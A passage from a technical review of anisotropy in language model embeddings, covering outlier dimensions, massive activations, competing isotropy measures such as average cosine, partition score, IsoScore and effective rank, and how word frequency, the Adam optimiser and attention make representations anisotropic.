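(The published figures for removing five dimensions are identical to those for three in every layer of every transformer. One of the two sets is probably a copying error, so the last column may really describe the removal of five.)

One to three dimensions account for almost all of the average cosine in these transformer layers, while the static vectors have no comparable dimension. In BERT's layer 11, a single dimension also determines which pairs look similar, and removing it leaves cosines almost unrelated to the original ones. The top dimension in GPT-2's layer 11 contributes over a quarter of the average but hardly any of the variation between pairs.

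XLNet has the most extreme values. In its last layer, one dimension averages 180, while the others average close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. If that dimension were constant, the shared-mean formula would give an average cosine of about 0.99. The measured value is 0.88, so the dimension must vary a good deal.

With five dimensions removed, the average cosine was at most 0.25 in every layer of all four models. The removal also changed Ethayarajh's self-similarity results. Occurrences of the same word were now clearly more alike than random words in every layer, including the last. Ethayarajh's conclusion that the upper layers of GPT-2 make representations almost maximally context-specific therefore seems to be mostly due to a few coordinates.

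Such dimensions also exist in newer models. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found a handful in every transformer it examined, at ten to a hundred times the median. Their share of the variance is more moderate. According to *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the largest dimension holds about 9% of the variance after centring, averaged over the models tested, and the top five hold about 19%. That is far more than an even share, but most of the variance after centring is in other dimensions.

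### Whether the models use these dimensions

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the dimensions that dominate the cosine also dominate the model's computation, in which case the cosine would reflect something important about the model. They set each dimension in the last four layers to zero, one at a time, and measured how much the model's predictions changed, averaging over 10,000 predictions. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

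In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominate the cosine hardly changed the models' predictions. These dimensions often mattered more than an ordinary dimension, but by far less than their share of the cosine would suggest. This mismatch was smaller in BERT. The values of these dimensions mostly depended on whether a token was a full stop or stood at the start of the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens that each came first in their input had an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for pairs of tokens in other positions.

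Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, seem to have found the opposite, but they disabled dimensions in all 12 layers of BERT at once. Disabling two outlier dimensions this way raised the model's loss from 2.30 to 4.53, while disabling two random dimensions had almost no effect. When they disabled the outlier dimensions only in the last layer, the model still worked. Later layers evidently rely on these dimensions, so removing them early does much more damage than removing them at the end.

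A further experiment by Kovaleva and colleagues suggests that removing the two dimensions loses little task information. When they disabled the dimensions in a BERT model already trained on the sentence similarity benchmark STS-B, its score fell from 88.8 to 44.7. The loss was only 1.6 points if they disabled the dimensions before training on the task. The rest of the network could evidently supply what the task required once it was trained without them.

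A model can need a number that is nearly the same for every input. The clearest case is that of massive activations, which are extreme values at a few positions in the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found them in two dimensions of LLaMA2-7B, at the starting token and the first full stop or line break. The values stay largely constant whatever the input. As *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) recounts, setting them to zero severely damages the model, but replacing them with their average does no significant harm. So the model needs the constant, though it conveys almost nothing about the text. (Massive activations affect the average cosine less than their size suggests, because they occur at few positions and the cosine divides by each vector's length.)

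Constant coordinates can also be useful in the last layer. If a coordinate has the value $a$ in every context, it adds $a$ times that type's entry in the unembedding matrix to the score of each type. A model could use this fixed bonus or penalty to favour common words.

In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in most of the eight models they studied, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters. Between 4 and 36 of the several thousand last-layer dimensions in each model had extreme values on at least half of all inputs. Setting these outlier dimensions to zero reduced next-token prediction accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia-12B and from 49.9% to 32.2% in Qwen-14B. Removing the same number of randomly chosen dimensions changed accuracy by no more than 0.1%. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, removing the outlier dimensions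 hardly affected accuracy.

These results limit how far Timkey and van Schijndel's finding generalises, since dominant dimensions in the last layer are clearly useful in most larger models. But setting a coordinate to zero removes its constant value along with its variation, so the lost accuracy does not show how much the coordinate conveys about a particular context. Such coordinates do convey something, since the values of many outlier dimensions in Pythia-12B correlate with the frequency of the word that the model predicts. However, this is a narrow kind of information for a measure of word similarity to depend on so heavily.

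### What standardisation recovers

Timkey and van Schijndel also tested whether the dominant dimensions obscure information about word meaning. Their main correction was to standardise each dimension to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences and compared the cosines for 4,577 word pairs with human similarity ratings from four datasets.

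Standardisation was the most reliable method. It brought the cosines closer to the human ratings in every layer of every model, except for the early layers of BERT. After standardisation, the last layers agreed with the ratings about as well as the middle ones, or better. Earlier work had found that this agreement collapses in the last layers, and many researchers concluded that these layers discard general word meaning to specialise in prediction. The standardised results show that the information was still in the vectors but the plain cosine didn't reveal it.

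Subtracting the mean alone also helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. The dominant dimensions in those layers have very high variance as well as a large mean, so centring lowered the average cosine, but one to three dimensions still determined which pairs looked similar. This is a real-model version of the ±10 example above, and it probably explains why Rajaee and Pilehvar found GPT-2's centred vectors spread around a line.

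### Equivalent models with different cosines

Two models can even make identical predictions and differ greatly in average cosine. A type's score is $h\cdot w$, where $h$ is the hidden representation and $w$ is the type's row of the unembedding matrix. Multiplying every $h$ by an invertible matrix $A$ and every $w$ by the inverse transpose of $A$ leaves every score unchanged. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) also set out the converse, that if the vectors span the whole space, any two models with the same output probabilities have hidden representations related by such a matrix. They argue that a measure of similarity between models should ignore these transformations, but cosine is in general unchanged only by rotations, reflections and uniform scaling.

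In the example with one coordinate at 10, we could divide that coordinate by 10 and multiply the matching column of the unembedding matrix by 10. The predictions would stay the same, but the expected cosine would fall from 0.5 to 1/101, or about 0.01. This is easy in a transformer with separate input and output embedding matrices, because the final normalisation step usually has an adjustable scale for each coordinate.

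Adding a vector $c$ to every hidden representation adds $c\cdot w$ to each type's score, which changes the predictions unless the output layer has a bias to compensate. Shifting every row of the unembedding matrix by the same vector, however, never changes the predictions. Subtracting the rows' mean $\mu$, for example, lowers every score by $\mu\cdot h$, which the softmax cancels. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, subtract the mean after every training step and note that this doesn't affect the probabilities, loss or gradients. The average cosine between the rows can therefore drop from near 1 to near 0 without changing the model's predictions.

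Training can produce similar differences between models of equal quality. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, trained several 290-million-parameter models on the same data to nearly the same loss. The average size of the largest dimension was 28.3 times the median in the standard model, and 6.8 times in a model that normalised the vectors inside its attention layers. A rough calculation shows how this could affect the cosine. If vectors have 1,000 coordinates of size 1 with random signs, plus one coordinate that is the same in every vector, their average cosine is 0.44 when the shared coordinate is 28.3 and 0.04 when it is 6.8. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, also suppressed massive activations by changing the normalisation, without making their models worse at predicting text.

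Gaps of this size also occur between well-known models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared last-token representations across different prompts and found average cosines of about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model and about 0.8 in a Pythia model. In the experiments of Macocco and colleagues, models from the Llama and Mistral families predicted the next token correctly 49.2% and 46.6% of the time, against 43.0% for Pythia-12B. Lower cosine similarity therefore goes with better performance in these three families, but they also differ in training data and architecture, and either could affect the cosine and the accuracy separately.

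## Other measures of isotropy and where they disagree

Evenly spread vectors have an average cosine near zero, but so do some very uneven ones, such as GPT-2's centred vectors, which lie around a line. In the simplest case, $N$ points are at a vector $v$ and $N$ points are at $-v$. The $N(N-1)$ same-side pairs have a cosine of 1 and the $N^2$ opposite pairs have a cosine of −1, so the average is $-1/(2N-1)$. With 500 points on each side that is −0.001, which most papers would call isotropic, even though all 1,000 points lie on one line, which is as uneven as a set of points can be.

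Statisticians who study directions have long known about this problem. The Rayleigh test, from 1919, checks whether $n$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions are spread evenly over all directions. Reverbel (2026), in *Addressing parity blindness of data-driven Sobolev tests on the hypersphere*, gives the test statistic as $dn$ times the squared length of the vectors' mean. That squared length equals the average cosine over all pairs, as the previous section showed, so the test and the average cosine share a weakness. *On the power of axial tests of uniformity on spheres* (2019) states that the Rayleigh test has no power against distributions that are symmetric about the origin.

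The Bingham test, from 1974, averages the squared cosines. The result is $1/d$ for evenly spread directions and 1 for the points on the line. But the test can't distinguish a vector from its opposite. If we start with an even spread and flip every vector in the lower half of the space into the upper half, all the vectors point upwards but no squared cosine changes. Reverbel therefore combines the two tests. Work on language models mostly uses other measures, which also miss some kinds of anisotropy.

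### The partition score

Mu and Viswanath's partition score comes from the normaliser in the RAND-WALK theory. For word vectors $v_w$ and a direction $c$ of length 1,

$$Z(c) = \sum_w \exp(c\cdot v_w), \qquad I = \frac{\min_c Z(c)}{\max_c Z(c)}.$$

Nobody can check every direction, so Mu and Viswanath check only the eigenvectors of $V^\top V$, where the matrix $V$ has one word vector per row. These eigenvectors are the principal directions of the uncentred word vectors.

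This shortcut can give too high a score because it includes each eigenvector but not its opposite. For a tight cloud of vectors at distance 3 from the origin, the normaliser per vector is about $e^3$ towards the cloud, 1 at right angles to it and $e^{-3}$ away from it. The full definition gives a score of about $e^{-6}$, or 0.0025, while the shortcut gives about $e^{-3}$, or 0.05.

Mu and Viswanath expand the exponential to show what the score depends on. To first order, the score is $(1-\|m\|)/(1+\|m\|)$, where $m$ is the mean vector, and it equals 1 only if the mean is zero. The second-order term adds the smallest and largest singular values of $V$, which must also be equal for a score of 1. The partition score therefore reflects both the vectors' directions from the origin and how evenly their variance is spread. The expansion helps explain the score but is not a way to compute it, because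 GloVe's mean vector has length 3.15, for which the first-order formula gives a negative number.

The score's dependence on scale, already mentioned for GPT-2, can be large. Shrinking the cloud in the example to a tenth of its size raises the shortcut's result from 0.05 to $e^{-0.3}$, or 0.74. The exponential makes the measure depend on magnitude, although Kulkarni and colleagues call it "magnitude agnostic". They themselves suggest that some of their models score low because the embeddings grew during training and the partition function amplified that growth.

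### IsoScore

Rudman and colleagues wanted a score for evenness of variance alone. Their procedure for points in $n$ dimensions is as follows:

1. Rotate the points onto their principal axes, so that the coordinates are uncorrelated, and compute the variances $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ along these axes.
2. Rescale the list of variances to length $\sqrt n$, which is the length of the list $(1,\dots,1)$.
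3. Measure the distance between the two lists and divide by $\sqrt{2(n-\sqrt n)}$, the largest distance possible. This gives the isotropy defect $\delta$, which is 0 for equal variances and 1 for points on a line.
4. Convert the defect into a number of dimensions in use, $k = (n-\delta^2(n-\sqrt n))^2/n$.
5. Rescale $k$, which lies between 1 and $n$, to a score between 0 and 1: $\text{IsoScore} = (k-1)/(n-1)$.

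Most of this cancels when we substitute one step into the next. The squared distance in step 3 is $2n$ minus twice the sum of the rescaled variances, and it follows that

$$k = \frac{(\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_n)^2}{\lambda_1^2+\dots+\lambda_n^2}.$$

The participation ratio, $k$, is an older measure of how many of the $n$ available dimensions a set of points uses. IsoScore is the participation ratio rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, computed both for 19 encoders, models that turn a sentence into a vector. When the participation ratio was divided by $n$, the two never differed by more than 0.002. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) suggests treating the distance between the list of variances and the list of ones as an angle, whose squared cosine is $k/n$.

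With variances of 3 and 1 in two dimensions, $k$ is 16/10 and the IsoScore is 0.6. With variances of 75 and 1, the IsoScore is about 0.03. If five of nine axes have equal variance and the other four have none, the IsoScore is exactly 0.5.

Neither the mean nor the overall scale of the points matters. A dominant dimension matters a great deal, though, because the formula squares the variances. Suppose that one of 768 dimensions holds half of the total variance and the other 767 share the rest equally. Then $k$ is only 4.0 and the IsoScore is 0.004, even though the points are perfectly even in all dimensions but one. Standardising that single coordinate would raise the score to 1. So one coordinate can account for a very low IsoScore, just as it can for a high average cosine. (Rudman and Eickhoff later made a version for use during training, IsoScore*.)

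### Effective rank and intrinsic dimension

Effective rank comes from signal processing. The ordinary rank of a matrix counts its non-zero singular values, however small they are, and as a whole number it is awkward to optimise. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, replaced it with a quantity that varies smoothly. They divide each singular value $\sigma_k$ by the sum of all of them and take the exponential of the entropy:

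$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big).$$

Singular values of (1, 1, 1, 1) give $p_k = 1/4$ each, an entropy of $\log 4$ and an effective rank of 4. For (10, 1, 1, 1), the shares are 10/13, 1/13, 1/13 and 1/13, which give an entropy of 0.79 and an effective rank of about 2.2. The ordinary rank is 4 in both cases. The effective rank always lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. Rotating the vectors or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change it.

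Two details of the definition affect comparisons between papers. It does not centre the matrix, so a shared mean counts as one more direction with a large singular value. It also uses singular values rather than variances, which are proportional to the squared singular values if the vectors are centred. Applying the same formula to the covariance matrix would base the shares in the example on (100, 1, 1, 1) and give an effective rank of 1.2 instead of 2.2. Kulkarni and colleagues also divide the effective rank by the largest possible rank to get a number between 0 and 1.

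Intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which points vary locally, so a curved thread has dimension 1 in a space of any size. The usual estimators use distances to nearest neighbours. The two-nearest-neighbour estimator, used in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest to get $\mu_i$, and estimates the dimension of $n$ points as $n/\sum_i\log\mu_i$. In many dimensions the two distances are nearly equal, so the logarithms are small and the estimate is large. An older estimator by Levina and Bickel uses more neighbours, and *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) points out that the number of neighbours sets the size of the region it describes. In all six language models in *Latent Semantic Manifolds*, intrinsic dimension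 peaks in the middle layers. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* observes that layer width cannot explain such patterns, because it is the same throughout a language model. But a high intrinsic dimension doesn't imply isotropy. Rudman and colleagues got an estimate of 2.0 for a two-dimensional cloud whether its variances were 1 and 1 or 75 and 1.

### The same vectors under four measures

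The formulas give very different results for some simple clouds of points. The clouds in the table all have 768 dimensions. The ball is a large Gaussian cloud with equal variance in every direction and an average squared length of 1. The shifted ball is the same cloud moved a distance of 3 from the origin, as in the earlier example with an average cosine of 0.9. The stretched cloud is centred and has half of its variance in one dimension. The line has half of its points at $v$ and half at $-v$, where $v$ has length 1. The partition scores come from the eigenvector shortcut.

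| | Average cosine | Partition score | Partition score, vectors 10 times as long | IsoScore | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 768 |
| Shifted ball | 0.9 | 0.05 | 10⁻¹³ | 1 | 552 |
| Stretched cloud | 0 | 0.78 | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.004 | 708 |
| Line | 0 | 0.65 | 0.0001 | 0 | 1 |

Average cosine and IsoScore give opposite results for every cloud except the ball. Effective rank and IsoScore agree about the line, but on the stretched cloud effective rank corresponds to 708 dimensions and IsoScore to 4. They differ because IsoScore squares the variances, while effective rank uses their square roots, which shrinks the difference between large and small ones.

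### Six tests for a measure of isotropy

Rudman and colleagues define isotropy as having a covariance matrix proportional to the identity, and from this definition they derived six requirements for a measure of isotropy. They tested each measure on artificial data, mostly Gaussian clouds of 100,000 points. IsoScore passed all six tests, and the table shows the results for the two older measures.

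| Test | What changes | What the score should do | Average cosine | Partition score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Each coordinate's mean, from 0 to 20 | Stay at 1 | Fails | Fails |
| Scale | All variances together, from 1 to 25 | Stay at 1 | Fails | Fails |
| Maximum variance | One variance out of ten, from 1 to 75 | Fall towards 0 | Fails | Passes |
| Rotation | The orientation of a stretched cloud | Stay the same | Passes | Fails |
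| Dimensions used | The number of dimensions with any variance, from 1 to 25 | Rise in a straight line from 0 to 1 | Fails | Fails |
| Global stability | The number of points in a ball around a line of 1,000 points | Rise from 0, reaching 0.5 at equal numbers | Fails | Passes |

Average cosine's most damaging failures are on maximum variance and dimensions used. Stretching a centred cloud, or flattening it to a line, leaves the average near zero. The partition score has a different problem with dimensions used. If some dimensions have a variance of 1 and the rest have a variance of 0, the expected ratio is $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61, regardless of how many there are of each.

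Two of the failures look less serious on closer inspection. Average cosine should pass the scale test, because multiplying all vectors by the same number cannot change the cosine between them. The main text describes the cloud in that test as centred, but the appendix gives every coordinate a mean of 3. As the variance grows, the shared mean matters less and the average cosine falls from about 0.9 to about 0.3. The measure therefore fails the scale test because it depends on the mean, which is also why it fails the mean test.

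The partition score probably fails the rotation test because of a coding error. The cloud has variances of 1.8 and 0.2 along its principal axes, so the expected score is $e^{0.1}/e^{0.9}$, or 0.45. Rudman and colleagues report 0.445 before rotation, but 0.673 and 0.669 after rotations of 120 and 240 degrees. They attribute the change to the eigenvector shortcut, which they say depends too strongly on the basis. But the eigenvectors rotate with the points, so the score should stay at 0.45. Evaluating the rotated cloud along the original cloud's axes would give an expected score of 0.67 for both rotations, almost exactly what they report.

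The larger reservation is that the tests are derived from the covariance matrix, so a score computed from that matrix will naturally do well on them. If isotropy instead means that vectors point equally in all directions, the score should fall when a ball of points moves away from the origin, and IsoScore would fail that test.

### What changes in GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT

Rudman and colleagues then computed IsoScore for every layer of GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), using text from Wikipedia. The score was below 0.18 in every layer, which corresponds to fewer than 140 of the 768 dimensions. They conclude that these models use even fewer dimensions than people had thought. They also write that GPT and GPT-2 scored so low that the models "do not even isotropically utilize a single dimension". That can't be literally true, because $k$ in their own formula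 is never below 1.

The measures also disagree on how isotropy changes with depth. Cai and colleagues concluded from average cosines that earlier layers are more isotropic than later ones, but isotropy measured with IsoScore did not decline significantly towards the top. Using the partition score, Rajaee and Pilehvar found that GPT-2 becomes steadily less isotropic in the upper layers, whereas RoBERTa's last layer is its most isotropic apart from the input layer. The decline in GPT-2 could partly be an effect of scale, if its vectors grow longer from layer to layer.

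Rudman and colleagues also dispute that these representations necessarily form a narrow cone. They are logically right, since a low IsoScore is compatible with any mean, including zero. But a high average cosine does indicate that the vectors point in similar directions, whatever their IsoScore.

They found lower average cosines than earlier studies and attribute the difference to sampling noise, because they drew 250,000 pairs where others had drawn as few as 1,000. I doubt this. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the average over 1,000 independent pairs has a standard error of at most 0.032. Noise of that size can't produce Ethayarajh's value near 1 for the last layer of GPT-2, and Timkey and van Schijndel got 0.89 for the same layer from 500,000 pairs. The lower averages more likely come from a difference in the text or in the exact point at which they read out the vectors.

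### When the origin matters

Rudman and colleagues say that a score that changes with the mean does not measure isotropy. That is correct under their definition, but average cosine is still useful to anyone who compares vectors by cosine. In the shifted ball, nearly all cosines lie within about 0.01 of 0.9, so a search system that treated any cosine above 0.8 as a match would match every text with every other. The average cosine reveals this problem, but the IsoScore does not, because it is still a perfect 1.

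Average cosine and IsoScore can rank real models differently. Among Parupudi's encoders, Mistral-7B is more isotropic than E5-large by average cosine (0.466 against 0.696) but much less isotropic by IsoScore (0.004 against 0.118). E5-large would have both a high average cosine and the higher IsoScore if its embeddings shared a large mean and their remaining variation was spread over many directions. Over all 19 encoders, the two measures rank models similarly, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 by my calculation from the published values. Almost all of that agreement comes from six encoders that do well on both measures. Among the other 13, all with average cosines above 0.4, the correlation is only about 0.07.

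Training can also change one property without the other. Meyer and Buys (2026), in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, continued training nine language models on African languages, with a penalty on high cosines. The average cosine in the last layer fell by 0.18 to 0.69, but IsoScore didn't rise in any model and fell slightly in most. In Qwen3 8B, the average cosine fell by 0.69 while IsoScore stayed the same to three decimal places. Shifting all the vectors together towards the origin would have this effect. Meyer and Buys therefore treat the two measures as complementary, which seems right.

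A finding about isotropy holds only for the measure used. High values can also mean opposite things, since a high average cosine similarity indicates anisotropy, while a high partition score or IsoScore indicates isotropy.

| Measure | Effect of a shared mean | Effect of scale | Effect of dominant dimensions | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | Raises it | None | Raise it if their values are similar for all vectors; little effect if positive and negative values cancel | Vectors point in similar directions |
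| Partition score | Lowers it | Longer vectors usually lower it | Lower it | The normaliser is nearly the same along all principal directions |
| IsoScore | None | None | Lower it sharply if their variance is large | Variance is evenly spread over the dimensions |
| Effective rank | Lowers it moderately, unless the vectors are centred first | None | Lower it moderately | Many directions have singular values of similar size |
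| Intrinsic dimension | None | None | Often little | Neighbouring points differ in many directions |

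## How training makes representations anisotropic

The vectors in a new model's embedding table are random and point in all directions about equally. Training brings them closer together, and researchers have attributed this to word frequencies, the optimiser and the attention mechanism. The cause matters for ranking models because an ordinary training setting may change the geometry of a model's embeddings without changing the model's quality.

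### What happens to a rare word

The frequency explanation concerns the rows of the unembedding matrix. Let $e_i$ be the row for type $i$, $h$ the hidden representation at some position, and $p_i$ the probability that the model gives to type $i$ as the next token. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes each row by

$$\Delta e_i = \eta\,(\delta_i - p_i)\,h,$$

where $\delta_i$ is 1 for the correct next token and 0 for every other type. The correct type's row moves towards $h$. All other rows move away from it, each in proportion to its probability.

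In a model with 50,000 types, a word such as "quokka" might make up one in a million tokens. Before training, the model gives every type a probability of about 1/50,000, or 0.00002. If this probability stayed the same over the first million tokens, "quokka" would be the wrong answer 999,999 times, and each time its row would move by $0.00002\,\eta h$ away from the current hidden representation $h$. These steps would largely cancel if the hidden representations pointed in all directions, but if the representations share a mean $m$, the steps add up to about $-20\eta m$. The single occurrence of "quokka" moves the row by almost $\eta h$ toward the hidden representation, so the net movement along the shared direction is about $-19\eta m$.

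Other rare words go through the same process, so their rows drift together, which is called the common enemy effect. The drift slows as the model learns that "quokka" is rare. Once the model gives the word a probability of one in a million, the many small steps away from $m$ balance the one large step towards $m$.

Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, developed a theory of this effect. They had noticed that almost all pairs of word vectors in a translation model had positive cosine similarity, whereas word2vec vectors spread out around the origin. Their model used weight tying, in which the input embeddings and the unembedding matrix share one table.

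The theory starts with a type that never occurs in the training text, so training only pushes its row away from hidden representations. If some direction has a negative inner product with every hidden representation, the loss keeps falling as the row moves that way, and no finite position minimizes it. Gao and colleagues prove that such a direction exists exactly when the origin lies outside the convex hull of the hidden representations (the smallest convex region that contains them all).

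Layer normalisation almost always ensures this. It shifts and rescales a vector's coordinates to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then multiplies coordinate $j$ by a learned scale $g_j$ and adds a learned offset $b_j$. The coordinates add up to zero before the last two operations, so every output satisfies

$$\sum_j \frac{h_j}{g_j} = \sum_j \frac{b_j}{g_j}.$$

Unless the right-hand side is exactly zero, all hidden representations lie on a plane that misses the origin, and the direction from that plane back towards the origin satisfies the theorem's condition. A rare type appears in very few sentences, and Gao and colleagues bound how far those sentences can move the best position for its vector. They conclude that the vectors of two rare types are likely to end up close together.

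The proof doesn't show that the shared push is large, because the plane may miss the origin by only a tiny distance. The theory also holds all other parameters fixed at well-trained values, while in practice the hidden representations change along with the rows. The layer normalisation argument doesn't cover many newer models, including the Llama family, because their normalisation neither subtracts the mean nor adds an offset.

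BERT allows a more direct check because its vocabulary includes 994 placeholder types that never occurred in training. Training therefore only pushed their output-layer rows away from hidden representations. These rows have an average cosine of 0.63 with those of a group of rare types but only 0.27 with those of a group of very common ones, as the frequency explanation predicts. A shift shared by the vectors explains most of the narrow cone that Gao and colleagues described. Subtracting the mean raises the partition score of one BERT table from 0.39 to 0.98, and that of the smallest GPT-2 from 0.12 to 0.91.

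Gao and colleagues also tried to fix this by adding the average cosine between the table's rows to the training loss. This penalty raised an English–German translation score (BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations) from 27.3 to 28.4 and lowered the perplexity of a small recurrent language model from 65.8 to 64.1, where lower is better. However, Zhang, Gao and colleagues prove in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that the degeneration can occur under certain conditions even with the penalty.

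### Adam and the shifted mean

*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) points out a gap in the common enemy explanation. The probabilities $p_i$ add up to 1, and so do the $\delta_i$, so under plain gradient descent the changes to all the rows add up to zero at every step and the mean of the table never moves. Rare words drift one way, but common words such as "the" move far enough the other way to balance them.

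Language models are rarely trained with plain gradient descent, however. The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient (the second moment). It divides the first by the square root of the second, so parameters with small gradients still take sizeable steps. Suppose plain gradient descent would move one common type by +9 along some direction and nine rare types by −1 each, for a total of zero. If Adam makes every step size 1, the total becomes 1 − 9 = −8, and the table as a whole shifts in the direction the rare types move.

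Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured the second moments during training and found them roughly proportional to word frequency (average $R^2$ of 0.85). A type 10,000 times rarer than another therefore gets an effective learning rate about 100 times as high. Their remedy, Coupled Adam, replaces each row's second moments with the average over the vocabulary. All types then have the same effective learning rate, and the changes to the rows add up to zero again.

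The first comparison of the two optimisers used models of 125 to 760 million parameters, 5 to 20 billion training tokens and three runs per setting. Coupled Adam raised the embedding table's partition score from 0.10–0.44 to 0.83–0.98. The correlation between the rows' cosine similarities and human ratings of word similarity rose from at most 0.16 to at least 0.55. Average accuracy on seven language benchmarks improved significantly in only three of the nine settings, none of them at the smallest data size, and the gains were 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points.

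The larger models were trained only once per setting. The models in the first two rows of the table were trained on about the amount of data that gives the best loss for a fixed amount of computation, and those in the last two rows were trained on four times as much data.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Partition score, Adam | Partition score, Coupled Adam | Accuracy, Adam | Accuracy, Coupled Adam |
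|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 26 billion | 0.50 | 0.96 | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| 2.6 billion | 52 billion | 0.51 | 0.86 | 45.1% | 44.1% |
| 1.3 billion | 105 billion | 0.40 | 0.82 | 44.6% | 44.7% |
| 2.6 billion | 210 billion | 0.34 | 0.65 | 49.0% | 49.2% |

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk conclude that Coupled Adam helps when there is enough data. They may be right, but gains of 0.1 and 0.2 points from single runs are too small to show it, since repeated runs of the smaller models varied by about as much. The table shows more clearly that accuracy can rise while isotropy falls. With each optimiser, extra data made both models less isotropic and more accurate.

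Two further experiments with a 125-million-parameter model support the same conclusion. Training the embedding table with gradient descent and momentum gave partition scores of 0.98 to 0.99, higher than Coupled Adam's, but a worse loss at every data size. In the second experiment, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk multiplied the shared second moment by different powers of two. The partition score ranged from 0.97 down to 0.01, while the loss stayed between 2.97 and 2.99 and accuracy between 34.8% and 35.3%. Much of that range is due to the length of the rows. In the run that scored 0.01, the length of the mean vector was only 6% of the average row length, which corresponds to an average cosine of roughly 0.004. But the average row length was about 22, which is enough to lower the partition score.

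### Anisotropy without words

A shifted mean in the embedding table doesn't by itself explain why hidden representations are anisotropic. As explained earlier, adding the same vector to every row of the unembedding matrix changes neither the predictions nor the gradients, so the loss doesn't move hidden representations in the direction of the table's shift. With tied weights, the shared vector also enters the model at the input, but later layers could remove it.

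Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested five language models that read characters or bytes and so lack a large vocabulary of rare words. Every one had a high average cosine in at least one layer. The models that also predict characters or bytes seemed even more anisotropic than those that predict words or word pieces. This is good evidence that rare words are not the only cause of anisotropy, although characters and bytes also differ greatly in frequency.

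Models for speech and images do not predict words from a table. The three speech models that Godey and colleagues tested, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper, had average cosines of at least 0.2 in every layer. Vision transformers varied more. MiT was isotropic, and ViT had low average cosines throughout. Most convolutional vision networks, which combine neighbouring pixels instead of using attention, were isotropic.

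Godey and colleagues tested whether a shared mean explains these values by checking whether layers with a longer mean vector also had a higher average cosine. The two rose together significantly in most token-level models, but not in GPT-2, HuBERT, one version of Whisper and two of the character-based models. They infer that drift does not always explain the values. But the test is poor, because the average cosine depends on the length of the mean relative to the lengths of the individual vectors, not on its absolute length. Each model also has few layers, and the result for GPT-2 depended on which correlation coefficient they used.

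Godey and colleagues' own explanation starts from attention. Each attention head computes a query and a key for every position. It then takes the inner products of one position's query with all the keys, and the softmax of these determines how much that position draws on each of the others. Attention is sharp when most of the weight goes to a few positions. Godey and colleagues added the same vector to all the inputs of an untrained transformer block. The outputs were always slightly more anisotropic than the inputs. Adding a long vector also made attention sharper, but adding a short one had little effect on sharpness.

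Godey and colleagues then followed one BERT model through training. In almost every head, the average query and the average key came to point in similar or opposite directions, which is very unlikely by chance in 64 dimensions. Attention became sharper over the same period. They suggest that training favours sharp attention, that sharp attention requires large inner products, and that queries and keys produce these by drifting along a shared axis.

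But large inner products are not enough. Write a query as $\bar q + q'$ and a key as $\bar k + k'$, where $\bar q$ and $\bar k$ are the averages. Then

$$q\cdot k = \bar q\cdot\bar k + q'\cdot\bar k + \bar q\cdot k' + q'\cdot k'.$$

For a given query, the first two terms are the same for every key, so the softmax cancels them. The alignment of the two averages makes the first term large, but this has no effect on attention. Drift can sharpen attention only through the third term, if keys differ from one another along the direction of the average query. That may well happen, but Godey and colleagues do not isolate this effect, and they acknowledge that their results show only correlations.

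### The large Pythia models

Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found that the large Pythia models are isotropic, and that they become so through changes to their final layer normalisation. They also report that anisotropic models do not develop during training in the way earlier theories predicted.

*Pythia* describes 16 models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order, so the training data cannot explain why the large models differ from the small ones. According to Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, Machina and Mercer attribute the large models' isotropy to the absence of weight tying. This explanation fits the role of the final normalisation, because a model with a separate unembedding matrix can rescale its last representations and compensate in that matrix. But the small Pythia models don't tie their weights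 either, so size or some other setting must also matter.

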